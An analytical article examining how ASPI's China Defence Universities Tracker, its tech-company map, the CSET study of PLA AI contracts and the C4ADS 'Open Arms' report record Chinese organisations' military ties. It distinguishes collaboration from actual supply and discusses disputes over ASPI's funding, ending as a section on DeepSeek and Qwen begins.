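# ASPI and Other Trackers of Chinese Technology Companies' Links to the Military

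## Military-civil fusion, ASPI, and the difference between a link and a supplier

Several organisations outside China keep public records of Chinese technology companies' and universities' links to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Since 2019 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, has published two of the best known, a map of technology companies' activities abroad and a tracker of universities' defence work. Researchers at Georgetown University have examined military contracts, and the US Defense Department keeps a list of "Chinese military companies". Governments, universities and businesses consult these records when they decide whom to deal with. The records cover different kinds of links. A company can appear in one because it shares a laboratory with a weapons university and in another because it won a tender, and only the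 tender involves selling to the armed forces.

### Military-civil fusion

Much of the foreign concern about these ties stems from a Chinese policy called military-civil fusion, which aims to join civilian and military research, industry and talent so that each sector strengthens the other. Deng Xiaoping called for "civil-military integration" from 1978, and The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* describes a programme that at first put the damaged civilian economy ahead of the army. Hu Jintao introduced the word "fusion" in his report to the Communist Party's 2007 congress. According to *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the new term meant closer coordination, a more even balance between military and civilian aims, and full integration of the two sectors, which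 the older policy had only combined.

Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy. Martinson (2026), in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, dates the change to a speech in March 2015. The 2016 five-year plan gave fusion its own subsection, and in 2017 the party set up a central commission for it with Xi as director. Every province then created its own commission.

American officials described the policy in very strong terms. Vice-President Mike Pence said in October 2019 that companies in China must share their technologies with the military "by law and presidential fiat", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo repeated the claim three months later. If they were right, every company in China would be a military supplier by default, and nobody would need a tracker. Joske (2019) is more careful in *China Defence Universities Tracker*, the report that launched ASPI's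 university database, writing that fusion does not mean that the barriers between the military and the rest of society have vanished. Joske also notes that many PLA procurement notices require bidders to hold secrecy clearances. The use of bidding suggests that the PLA does not routinely take what it wants from companies, but it does not show whether a company could refuse a direct demand.

The term has since become rare in public. *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (The Wire China, 2024) counted at least ten uses in the 2016 plan and none in the 2021 plan. China's March 2026 plan does not contain it either. Liza Tobin, China director at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, told the magazine that American officials had chosen to talk about the policy constantly: "We made it radioactive." The drafters' recommendations for the 2021 plan instead used the phrase "unity between the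 PLA and the people," which Defense One (2021) traced to Mao.

Martinson argues that the policy continued without its name. The party's charter, as revised in 2022, still lists fusion among seven strategies, and Shandong province's fusion commission was active in 2025. In 2016, a civilian marine laboratory and the navy's submarine academy founded a "Joint Laboratory for Maritime MCF" in Qingdao. It is now called the "Joint Laboratory for Applied Marine Science and Technology" and still works on undersea warfare. Martinson also claims that an unpublished national fusion plan almost certainly exists, but supports this with weaker evidence, an appendix in which Guangdong province listed a forthcoming fusion plan of its own.

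Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration and the Building of China's Strategic Power*, adds that Xi now promotes a "bigger, bolder, and broader" project to link the civilian economy, the military and national security. The two accounts are broadly compatible, and both imply that anyone compiling a tracker by searching for the phrase "military-civil fusion" will find fewer links after 2019, even if the number of links has not changed.

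### Who does what in the defence industry

The PLA buys its weapons and equipment from the defence conglomerates, which are large state-owned groups such as CETC (military electronics) and Norinco (armaments). ASPI counted twelve of these conglomerates in 2019. The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, whose Equipment Development Department is responsible for weapons and equipment.

SASAC, the commission that holds the Chinese state's shares in state-owned companies, owns the conglomerates. It also owns phone carriers and oil companies, so a SASAC shareholding is poor evidence of defence work. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the defence industry through a subordinate agency, SASTIND, which manages defence production and research. MIIT also regulates China's telecoms and software companies, so dealings with it are unremarkable for any technology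 firm. Dealings with SASTIND are better evidence of defence work.

The same bodies carry out research. Conglomerates take on the large projects, institutes belonging to the conglomerates or the military develop key components, and universities do the frontier work. Joske found that by 2009 the PLA and SASTIND jointly supervised 74 top-tier defence laboratories, many of them inside civilian universities. CETC has helped supervise a university in Chengdu since 2006. Each year the conglomerates and the nuclear weapons programme sponsor 2,000 students, who must then work for their sponsor for five years.

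A private company can enter this system by bidding to the PLA directly, subcontracting for a conglomerate, or joining a research project. For classified weapons work it needs security credentials, which come in three classes roughly equivalent to confidential, secret and top secret. SASTIND, the Equipment Development Department and the state secrets administration oversee these credentials. Joske treats a university's credentials as a sign that it takes part in defence projects. This is a fair reading, since few institutions would submit to secrecy inspections without good reason, but a clearance only permits the work and does not show that the holder ever received an order.

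### ASPI and its funders

The Australian Government set ASPI up in 2001 and owns it outright. The defence minister appoints its governing council, which includes a nominee of the opposition leader. It had 66 staff in June 2025. The table compares the income ASPI (2021) reported for the year it launched the university tracker with the figures in its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025).

| Source of income (A$ million) | 2019–20 | 2024–25 |
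| --- | --- | --- |
| Australian Defence Department, operating grants | 4.00 | 6.50 |
| Other Australian federal funding | 3.64 | 2.98 |
| Overseas governments | 1.89 | 1.44 |
| of which United States | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| Arms companies | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Other private companies | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Total, including smaller sources | 11.41 | 14.31 |

The US government helped fund both China databases. In 2019–20 the State Department paid A$762,560, through an intermediary, for several projects that included the company map. The US Embassy in Canberra paid A$400,577 for research that included the university tracker. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025) also acknowledges the State Department's support for the tracker's 2019 launch.

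The size of that support became a political dispute almost immediately. In February 2020, Labor Senator Kim Carr told the Australian Senate that ASPI was taking nearly $450,000 from the State Department to track research ties with China. *The think tank behind Australia's changing view of China* (Robin, 2020) reported ASPI's response that the true figure was less than half that. If both sides meant the embassy grant, both may have been roughly right, since the whole grant is close to Carr's figure and ASPI's accounts do not show how much of it went to the tracker.

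### The dispute over independence

China's government has complained about ASPI for years. In 2020 an employee of its Canberra embassy listed the funding of an "anti-China thinktank" among 14 grievances against Australia. In March 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that American defence and diplomatic agencies and arms dealers had long funded the institute, that it served its donors' interests, and that it had spread "a long list of lies".

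Some Australian critics make a similar case about money. Bob Carr, a former foreign minister, called ASPI a "pro-war Austral-American think tank" that takes funds from armaments companies, in a post quoted by Pearls and Irritations' *The incredible shrinking ASPI* (2023). Michelle Fahy, writing for Declassified Australia in 2021, described its ties to weapons makers as a case of "state-capture". James Laurenceson, of the Australia-China Relations Institute in Sydney, was more measured. *With China-Taiwan tensions ratcheting up, is Australia getting best advice* (Laurenceson, 2022) argued that foreign governments and arms makers have their own interests in what ASPI publishes, and that ASPI does not offer a range of views on China despite its public funding.

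Arms companies supplied about 3 per cent of ASPI's income in both years, which gives little support to its critics. American funding made up a larger share, about 12 per cent in 2019–20, and mattered more to the China research than to ASPI as a whole. When the Trump administration paused State Department grants in 2025, ASPI suspended some of that research, Capital Brief reported. Funding from technology companies has received less attention. Cisco, which competes with Huawei in network equipment, gave A$100,000 in 2024–25 for a project on "high-risk" technology vendors in the Asia-Pacific. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Chinese cloud companies, have also been sponsors.

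An unnamed retired Australian security figure quoted in Inside Story said some of ASPI's research was genuine and valuable, "but all of it was directed to proving a point". That is a charge of one-sided selection, which does not depend on who funds ASPI. It is harder to answer than a complaint about sponsors because every item in a one-sided selection can be true.

In its defence, ASPI says it has many funders and names them all, controls its own editorial decisions, and has reviewers inside and outside the institute check its work. In a statement to the Australian Senate in October 2025, it added that it holds no institutional views and that its analysts publish under their own names. ASPI was blunter in *ASPI's China research* (2020), published on its commentary site, The Strategist, where it complained that critics had offered "simple jibes" instead of engaging with the findings.

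That last reply has some force, because the critics have confused motive with accuracy. Who paid for a database is relevant to why ASPI studied Chinese universities and not some other country's, which facts it looked for, and how alarming a label it chose. But a reader can check whether a cited document is real and means what ASPI takes it to mean without knowing anything about the funders. For example, ASPI's evidence that the Beijing Institute of Technology holds top-secret credentials is the university's own announcement from 2006. Mao's word "lies" is a claim about accuracy, and to support it she would need to point to a forged, misread or mistranslated document rather than to ASPI's donors.

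Readers cannot always check ASPI's sources. Some Chinese universities and agencies deleted pages after the tracker came out, and ASPI keeps the dead links because a few were the last public evidence of things such as clearance levels. Where no archived copy survives, readers have to trust ASPI's account of the page, so ASPI's motives matter again.

### Five kinds of tie

An authentic document can still support less than a reader infers from it. For example, proof that a company runs a laboratory with a weapons university does not by itself show that the company supplies the military. The documented ties fall into five kinds, each illustrated below with an invented company.

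1. A general tie to the party or state. A software firm has a Communist Party committee among its staff, and a provincial investment fund owns 3 per cent of its shares.
2. Shared research, staff or training with a defence body. A speech-recognition firm opens a joint laboratory with a university that trains missile engineers, and takes its doctoral students as interns.
3. A sale of ordinary commercial goods to the military. An army supply depot orders 200 office laptops from a computer maker's standard catalogue.
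4. A contract or subcontract for military capability. A conglomerate that is building a radar pays an AI firm to write the software that tells aircraft from birds.
5. Military use of a freely downloadable product. A PLA institute downloads an AI model that a company has released to everyone, and adapts it for war games. The company receives nothing and may never find out.

Supply needs a seller, a buyer, and something that passes between them on agreed terms. The laptop order and the radar contract have all three. The party committee and the provincial shareholding deliver nothing to anyone. The joint laboratory may well deliver something, but a record of it shows only that people worked together, not what the armed forces got from the work. Leaving it out of "supply" does not make it harmless, since its results could matter more to a missile programme than any number of laptops. If a conglomerate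 then contracts and pays the laboratory to develop a particular component, that is supply. The military gets something useful from the downloaded model, but the company made no deal with the military and gave it only what everyone else got.

Real cases can be hard to classify. Unitree, a Chinese maker of four-legged robots, said in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications to its robots. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks largely accepted this and argued that it was the central problem, because the robots reached the military with "no classified contract, and no corporate consent". But unlike a free download, each robot had a buyer. If the PLA bought from Unitree, that was an ordinary sale. If a dealer bought the robots and resold them, the dealer was the military's supplier and Unitree was the manufacturer.

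An ordinary sale is much weaker evidence of a military role than a contract for equipment designed for the military. Armies run offices, canteens and hospitals, and buy what any large organisation buys. The laptop order suggests little more than that the firm is willing to sell to the army, since the firm would have built the same machine anyway and the depot could have bought from a competitor. The radar contract has a military purpose written into its specification, so the firm had to know what it was making. It probably also needed security credentials before it could see the requirements.

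The gap narrows when an ordinary product is also useful in combat. A small drone or a rack of AI servers can come from the same catalogue as the laptops and be used to help find targets. How military such a sale is depends largely on which unit placed the order and what it said the goods were for, so readers can't judge it from a purchase notice that omits those details.

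## What ASPI's company map and university tracker record

### The company map

ASPI launched its company map in April 2019, and *Mapping China's technology giants* (Cave, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first 12 companies. That November, *Mapping more of China's tech giants* (Cave, Ryan and Xu, 2019) added 11 names. Most were AI and surveillance firms such as SenseTime, iFlytek and Dahua, but one, BeiDou, is the Chinese government's satellite navigation system. In June 2021 ASPI added Ant Group, Inspur, Ping An Technology and Nuctech, bringing the total to 27.

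An entry on the map marks something a company has or does outside China, such as a data centre, an undersea cable, a 5G deal or a research laboratory. The map had more than 3,800 entries by June 2021, according to The Strategist's *Mapping China's Tech Giants* (2021). ASPI aimed to show the companies' reach abroad and explain their relations with the party-state at home. It did not set out to record defence sales, and a sale to a PLA unit in Nanjing would not get an entry.

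ASPI's count from November 2019, as reproduced by the legal news site JD Supra, included 447 university and research partnerships. At least 195 of them, or 44 per cent, came from universities taking part in Seeds for the Future, a Huawei programme for students. A student programme and a joint laboratory each count as one partnership, so the total is a poor guide to how much research the companies do with universities.

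ASPI also wrote a profile of each company, with sections on party-state activities, work in Xinjiang, privacy policies and the effects of Covid-19, but none on the military. The Xinjiang sections mostly concern surveillance, and Cave and colleagues wrote that some companies had repeatedly obscured their work there, even when appearing before foreign parliamentary committees. That is a serious finding about human rights, but it does not establish a link to the military, because a company can sell cameras to the police without selling anything to the PLA.

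In 2018, The Strategist's *Much ado about Huawei (part 1)* made a more direct case about the PLA. It cited a US congressional inquiry that had obtained documents from a former Huawei employee in 2012. The documents reportedly showed the company providing "special network services" to what the employee believed was an elite PLA cyber-warfare unit. The post added that Huawei was "probably" still doing defence-related research, and pointed to its part in a state technology programme with links to dual-use (civilian and military) technology. A 2022 paper from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) found "no convincing evidence" that Huawei is military-backed or has deep ties with the PLA. The documents are the more serious evidence, because providing network services to a PLA unit could well count as supplying the military, but only the employee's belief identifies the customer as a PLA unit.

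The June 2021 relaunch seems to have been the map's last general update. *See Inside China’s Defense Research Ecosystem*, a brochure from Carahsoft, which sells software to the US government, offers three ASPI trackers and does not mention the map. The old data are still useful for studying the companies' dealings in a particular region. *Chinese AI Investment and Commercial Activity in Southeast Asia*, from Georgetown University's CSET, uses the map's records of AI-related activity for this purpose.

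### How the university tracker works

Alex Joske's research on universities began with the PLA's own scientists. In *Picking flowers, making honey* (2018), he reported that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 of them to train and work in foreign universities between 2007 and 2017, some under civilian cover. One rocket-force scientist, whom Norway expelled in 2015, had claimed to come from the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology, a cover name for a PLA university. The China Defence Universities Tracker, released in November 2019, extended the research to civilian universities that do military work.

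The analysts relied mainly on Chinese-language web pages of universities and government agencies, and also used media reports and foreign government sites. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the universities themselves, which have little reason to invent a defence laboratory but may well exaggerate the importance of one they have.

One indicator is a "joint construction" agreement between SASTIND, the defence industry agency, and the ministry or province that runs a university. SASTIND then funds defence research at the university, supports new laboratories and helps it join military projects. Joske found 101 such agreements since 1999, covering 61 universities. At least 38 of the agreements dated from 2016.

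The analysts also found more than 160 defence laboratories in civilian universities. The laboratories' official English names often hide their purpose. Joske identified 53 defence laboratories under the Ministry of Education, a kind that nobody had studied before, usually called "Ministry of Education Laboratory (B-category)". Joske also counted more than 400 designated defence research areas, which are subjects, such as armament technology, that SASTIND has approved at a particular university.

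By late 2017, more than 150 universities held security credentials, which allow them to do classified weapons work. Lower-level credentials were common, but Joske could identify only eight universities with top-secret ones.

The last main indicator is espionage or misconduct, which Joske linked to at least 15 civilian universities. This category covers spying, breaches of export controls, and cases where the US government had named a university as an alias for China's nuclear weapons programme. It includes accusations as well as convictions.

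ASPI calculates a risk rating from a matrix of these indicators, the type of agency that supervises the university, and the level of the university's partnership with the defence industry. The table gives the 2019 results.

| Type of institution | Very high | High | Medium or low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLA institutions | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Security and intelligence institutions | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Defence conglomerates | 12 | 0 | 0 |
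| Civilian universities | 20 | 23 | 44 |
| Total | 92 | 23 | 44 |

The rating distinguishes only among civilian universities, because every military, security and conglomerate entry gets the top grade. This has led people to misread the totals. Pearls and Irritations' *Undue influence?* (2020), an article hostile to ASPI, described the tracker as a list of 159 universities with 92 at "high risk", but only 20 of those 92 were civilian universities and 12 were not universities.

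The Seven Sons of National Defence, universities under MIIT with a long history of weapons research, have the closest military ties in the civilian group. They are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. All seven had accreditation for top-secret weapons work. According to Joske, about half of their research spending went to defence, and more than 10,000 of their graduates joined the defence research sector each year, just under 30 per cent of those who found jobs.

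### Harbin Institute of Technology

Harbin would probably stay in the top grade under any sensible weighting. The university reported spending ¥1.97 billion (about A$400 million) on defence research in 2018, which was 52 per cent of its research budget and not far below the Australian Defence Department's whole science and technology budget. ASPI's tracker profile, *Harbin Institute of Technology*, lists top-secret credentials and ten major defence laboratories. CASC, a conglomerate that makes ballistic missiles and satellites, has run a joint centre with the university since 2008, funded at ¥10 million a year. CASIC, another missile maker, agreed in 2010 to create five joint laboratories on subjects including guidance and control. In 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Harbin, stating that the university had sought American technology for Chinese missile programmes.

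But the same profile also shows that some of the counts are unreliable. ASPI used to list 47 designated defence research areas for Harbin and now lists 10, because MIIT and SASTIND replaced the old classification and capped each of 53 universities at 10 areas. Harbin regrouped its 47 fields without cutting any, so the count fell by almost 80 per cent with no sign of a fall in defence research. Because of the cap, the number of areas also no longer distinguishes the strongest defence universities from one another.

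ASPI's count of ten laboratories also involves some judgement. Eight have "national defence" in their Chinese names, but the other two, for welding and robotics, are state key laboratories without an official defence designation. ASPI has a reason to include the welding laboratory, which opened a joint laboratory with the military aircraft maker AVIC in 2013.

### Testing the ratings

ASPI names the main factors in the matrix on its public pages but does not give their weights, so outsiders cannot recalculate any of the ratings. It asks readers who want to know more to get in touch. Knowing the weights hardly matters for Harbin, but they might determine whether a university with one defence laboratory, a low-level clearance and an old espionage allegation is rated medium or high.

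ASPI also sometimes goes outside the matrix. It rates Shanghai University as high risk, partly for its links to China's territorial claims in the South and East China seas. The university builds uncrewed boats, and one of them surveyed more than 20 islands and reefs in disputed waters in 2013 alongside a coast guard ship. A foreign partner might reasonably worry about helping to press a territorial claim, but the rating is supposed to measure closeness to the military. The Strategist's *Shanghai University’s uncrewed vessels support China’s maritime push* attributes the same rating to defence research, industry ties and SASTIND supervision, and reports that researchers from the boat institute later worked on projects for the navy's equipment department. So the university might have been rated high risk anyway, but nobody outside ASPI can tell without knowing the weights.

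Joske reported that universities with strong military links are disproportionately involved in theft and espionage. Four of the Seven Sons had been implicated in espionage or export violations, compared with roughly 11 of the other 80 civilian universities in the tracker. This large difference supports paying attention to military links, but it can't validate the tracker's ratings, because they are based partly on known espionage cases.

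For anyone interested in companies, the biggest gap in ASPI's university tracker is the omission of private suppliers to the military. The tracker covers 12 state-owned defence conglomerates but not their hundreds or thousands of subsidiaries. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei have no rating, which is not evidence for or against military links.

### "Not a blacklist"

ASPI says the tracker is not a blacklist. It gives the example of a small Western college seeking a Chinese partner for a summer language programme, which has much less reason to worry about defence ties than a large research university. ASPI also writes that the tracker is not "a tool for profiling individuals". This is hard to reconcile with Joske's 2019 report, which recommended that Australia's Department of Home Affairs use the tracker in screening visa applicants.

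Officials soon used the tracker to question individuals. In 2020 the Australian Research Council, which awards federal research grants, asked universities to investigate academics whose Chinese partner universities ASPI had rated as high risk. Pearls and Irritations reported that the council's letter linked to the tracker. The council's head, Sue Thomas, told a Senate committee that universities felt ASPI's research was "not a good source of information". She knew of no academic who had breached export controls. ASPI publicly apologised to one academic. The apology concerned a claim about a person and does not show that any university's rating was wrong, but such mistakes become likely when an institution's rating counts against everyone who has worked with it.

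Scholars mostly criticize the wider system in which the tracker is one tool. Laurenceson and Sun (2026), in *Weaving a cocoon to imprison itself*, object that Australian universities are often told to consult lists of Chinese universities that the US government produced or funded. They report that the share of the council's science and technology grants involving China has halved since 2019, while China's scientific output has surged. UTS (2023) and Cooney O'Donoghue (2024) also found steep declines. These findings don't isolate the tracker's effect, because it came out in the same month as the government's guidelines on foreign interference in universities and a few months before the pandemic closed Australia's borders.

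Laurenceson and Sun also argue that most university science is fundamental research meant for publication, so intelligence officers have no need to steal it. Joske had anticipated this argument in 2019 and replied that a foreign partner can misuse training and expertise as well as results. His reply is convincing in the case of a missile engineer who spends a year in a foreign materials laboratory, but much less so for undergraduate teaching.

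In August 2026 Australia's foreign minister cancelled a joint college between the Australian National University and Shandong University, which was to teach science undergraduates in China for three years before they moved to Canberra. ASPI had warned of Shandong University's links to the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons. Sun (2026) argues that the decision blurred the line between education and research, a distinction consistent with ASPI's own example of the language programme. It is unclear how much ASPI's warning influenced the decision, because the assistant minister who defended the cancellation cited a US list of foreign research institutions to which Shandong University had just been added.

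### The 2025 expansion and the paywall

In September 2025 ASPI added about 20 institutions to the tracker, for a total of more than 180, and expanded the entries for more than 60. The new material covers research rankings and partnerships with Russian institutes and defence conglomerates. It also includes data from the company WireScreen on the corporate ties and technology purchases of about 50 institutions. ASPI also revised the risk ratings, and The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker* attributed the change to universities' deeper partnerships with state-owned arms makers.

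At the same time ASPI put the tracker behind a paywall. ASPI says on its *Help & Support* page that it did this for financial sustainability and because others frequently republished its work. Of the 186 institutions listed, only Harbin, Peking University and Shanghai University still have free profiles. ASPI explains each rating in the profile's opening sentence, so readers without a licence can now check the reasoning only for these three.

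In April 2026 ASPI added a section on research with Iran, and in September it added 16 more institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which it does not rate, and eight universities in Hong Kong and Macau. It has built a China Little Giants Tracker, which covers companies that hold a government designation for specialised smaller firms in favoured industries. The Chinese government gives this designation to companies it considers useful, and it is not in itself a military tie. Carahsoft markets the tracker to US agencies as a way to assess supply-chain risks.

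### What a research partnership with a company proves

The big technology companies now appear in a section of the expanded profiles called "Research Centres and Dual Use Technologies". In June 2026 the former Zhuhai campus of Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, became the University of Southern Guangdong. At its launch ceremony, the new university signed agreements with Alibaba, Huawei, JD.com, China Mobile, UBTECH, NetEase Youdao, Kingdee and Inspur to build eight "modern industry colleges". ASPI added the agreements to Beijing Institute of Technology's profile that August.

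The agreements show that eight companies promised to help set up colleges at a university with a defence background. ASPI's note gives no research topic, budget or military partner. In China an industry college is usually a teaching unit, where a company helps to design courses and takes students on placements. The choice of partners is consistent with this, since Kingdee makes accounting software and NetEase Youdao sells online education. It also matters whether the university's new name marks a real separation from Beijing Institute of Technology. The institute has top-secret credentials, but an independent university would need its own.

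Even when a company and a defence university do research together, the benefit may go to the company rather than the PLA. The Strategist described the new company-sponsored centres as putting research "straight into the hands of companies" that can sell it. Companies also want the graduates. Huawei hired more of Harbin's class of 2018 than AVIC did. The PLA could still benefit, since the same professors may also work on military projects and use what they learn from the joint research.

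Other entries under the same heading are much stronger evidence of defence work. In July 2026 ASPI added a research centre that Tianjin University runs with a subsidiary of CASIC, a missile maker. Joint papers can be even more informative, because they list the people, the subject and often the military unit. In 2019 Bloomberg found ten papers that Huawei employees had written with PLA researchers. A 2019 column in the Taipei Times pointed out that Huawei and the military had each published thousands of papers, but also that many sensitive projects never appear online. The ten papers show actual collaboration with the PLA, which the Zhuhai agreements do not, but neither the papers nor the agreements show a sale.

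## What published military contracts show about who supplies the PLA

A military award notice is better evidence of supply than a joint paper or a shared laboratory because it lists the buyer, the winner, the goods and usually the price. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used 2,857 of these notices from 2023 and 2024 to find out who sells AI-related goods and services to the PLA. They know of no published analysis of a larger set. An earlier CSET study covered nearly 350 contracts from 2020.

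### How the study found its contracts

The researchers first searched PLA notices for several hundred Chinese terms, such as "neural network" and "swarm". They then checked the project titles against longer lists of AI and non-AI keywords, and separately had OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini model judge each notice against a written definition. They accepted the answer if the two methods agreed; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided.

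The definition is broad, covering anything that may involve developing or deploying AI, hardware that may run it, and data collection or labelling, but excluding medical systems. The AI keywords for titles include "server", "software" and "drone". A contract in the dataset can therefore be for a few servers or for a targeting algorithm, so the total of 2,857 contracts is not a count of military AI systems.

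The same OpenAI model extracted the winner, the other bidders and the prices, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. They also consulted websites and company registrations for organisations with at least two contracts. When a company reported that it belonged to a larger group, they credited its contracts to the group, which reduced 439 repeat winners to 338. This step matters most for conglomerates such as CETC, whose many subsidiaries would otherwise look like separate small firms.

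### Who won

The notices list 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract and 338 won two or more. The top 15 winners included seven state-owned defence groups, three of the Seven Sons universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The academy and its institutes won 92 contracts, and CETC won 90.

But most of the 338 repeat winners were companies that do not report state ownership. McFaul and colleagues call these nontraditional vendors. The table compares them with the other two groups. The contract count for state-owned firms is estimated from the study's totals and averages.

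| Repeat winners | State-owned firms | Research institutions | Nontraditional vendors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organisations | 40 | 55 | 243 |
| Contracts | about 410 | 423 | 764 |
| Disclosed value ($ million) | 242.9 | 43.4 | 100.8 |
| Average disclosed value ($) | 747,340 | 161,438 | 170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts but only about 26 per cent of the disclosed contract value, compared with 63 per cent for the state-owned firms. The typical nontraditional vendor had about three small contracts in two years.

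The "nontraditional" label also covers companies with ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, which won six contracts, counts as a nontraditional vendor although two provincial-level governments have invested heavily in it and its founder helped design fighter jets at a state aircraft institute. It sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state-owned sector supplying a complete weapons system. McFaul and colleagues accept that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Their contracts show that the PLA buys from companies outside the old conglomerates, but not that those companies are independent of the government.

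The study also found that all three groups won a little over 60 per cent of the contracts they bid for. The researchers think this challenges the idea that state firms face little competition, but the evidence is weak. Notices list at most the three best bids, so many losing bidders are missing, and small software firms may mostly have competed with one another while the conglomerates competed for larger jobs.

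### The scale of the contracts

Only 2,090 of the notices give a value. These total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year, so two years of these contracts would amount to less than 0.2 per cent of a single $300 billion budget. Either the PLA spends little on AI or it buys most of it out of public view, and the notices don't show which. But McFaul and colleagues think the notices almost certainly understate what the PLA buys, because they include nothing classified.

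Purchases seem to be growing. The researchers are missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so the fairest comparison is between May to December of each year. The number of notices in those months rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 per cent (the study reports 16 per cent).

The researchers do not claim that their dataset represents all the PLA's AI purchases. Their finding about nontraditional vendors also excludes the 1,222 organisations that won a single contract, which the study did not classify. Some later accounts omit these organisations. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), a repost of an article from The Diplomat, describes the 338 as the organisations that won AI-related PLA contracts.

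### A check on ASPI's university ratings

The contracts also provide a partial test of ASPI's university tracker, using evidence that ASPI did not choose. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, ASPI rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and did not list the other eight. In 2019 ASPI had split civilian universities almost evenly between those two groups, so universities with higher ratings seem to win more military contracts.

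ASPI's risk ratings correspond only loosely to who wins military contracts, and a low rating or a missing entry does not rule out military work. East China Normal University, which ASPI rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which was not in the tracker, won a contract for a prototype that lets a swarm navigate together.

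### Which companies on ASPI's map appear

Among six of the best-known companies on ASPI's map (Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, SenseTime and iFlytek), the study connects only iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, to a contract winner. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor. One military capability contract was for speech processing and translation, and another was for a decision-support system.

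The contracts went to iFlytek Digital, not iFlytek itself. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but McFaul and colleagues found that the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership were iFlytek executives. The contracts therefore show that a business closely tied to iFlytek's management supplies the PLA, but they are somewhat weaker evidence that iFlytek itself does.

McFaul and colleagues describe no contracts for the other five companies. They discuss only a small share of the 338 repeat winners individually, so any of the five might have won a few. None is likely to have won 20 or more, because iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor that did, and all five would presumably count as nontraditional vendors too. Only five repeat winners had their headquarters in Zhejiang, Alibaba's home province, which makes it less likely that Alibaba was one of them.

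How much this absence means depends on the product. The study's title keywords for AI included "server", "cloud platform" and "Pangu", the name of Huawei's AI models. If Huawei or Alibaba had regularly sold such products to the PLA in public tenders under their own names, the study should have found many of the sales. But the list of non-AI keywords included "communication", so the study would probably have excluded sales of network equipment, Huawei's main product.

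A study of public notices would also miss some sales. Classified purchases do not appear in the notices, and a company that does well in a public tender can later receive contracts by invitation. A notice names the winning bidder but not necessarily its subcontractors or the dealer that sold it parts.

A company's products can reach the armed forces through resellers, as the case of the American chipmaker Nvidia shows. The Wire China found that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations under US export restrictions for their military ties. One of the buyers was a PLA unit. Some tenders asked for Nvidia products, but the records did not show that every deal included them.

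Huawei's chips also appear to reach the PLA through a private supplier. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that sells AI hardware to the PLA and a missile-making conglomerate under contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi. Its computing equipment runs mainly on Huawei processors. A Reuters investigation, which The Jerusalem Post carried in October 2025, also found that PLA affiliates were seeking and using Huawei chips. Huawei declined to comment on military deployment of its chips, and 100 Trust did not answer questions about its relationship with Huawei.

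The published evidence does not show whether Huawei was a subcontractor on 100 Trust's military orders or only made parts that 100 Trust bought on the open market. The presence of a chip does not settle the question either. Reuters found 35 patent applications from a PLA university and the Seven Sons that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips and only 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend hardware, but few people would conclude from those counts that Nvidia supplies the PLA more willingly than Huawei does.

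### "Open Arms" and the trail of company records

*Open Arms* (Angliviel de la Beaumelle, Spevack and Thorne, 2019), a report from the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, looked for hidden suppliers by starting from 51 known participants in the defence supply chain rather than from contracts. These were 11 state-owned contractors, the Seven Sons, six investment funds and 27 private manufacturers from a PLA procurement website. The researchers used China's corporate registry to add the direct shareholders and subsidiaries of all 51, giving a sample of 1,665 organisations. They then searched trade and investment records for these organisations and analysed 8,430 military procurement announcements.

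They used this to draw up 14 "risk signals" that a company takes part in the defence economy. Some are close to proof of a military role, such as a military production licence or military representatives in a factory. Others, such as attending a defence conference or working with a defence university, show only that the company has some link to the military.

Angliviel de la Beaumelle and colleagues include the case of China South Rail, a train manufacturer that bought a British technology company. In the years after the purchase, China South Rail made breakthroughs in producing semiconductors in China while joining defence programmes, applying for military production licences and entering the market for military vessels. They report that the British semiconductor technology ended up in Chinese naval aviation and weapons systems.

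A search for AI contracts would probably miss this link, because the important transaction was a train maker's purchase of a foreign company. But tracing ownership can also lead a researcher to companies that sell nothing to the armed forces, such as a conglomerate's subsidiary that makes only civilian goods. C4ADS itself warned against reading the signals as evidence of illegal conduct.

### DeepSeek and Qwen in military documents

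Since early 2025, much of the attention has moved from companies to the AI models they release. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, and Alibaba, which develops Qwen, let anyone download some of their models, so the military can use them without involving the developer.

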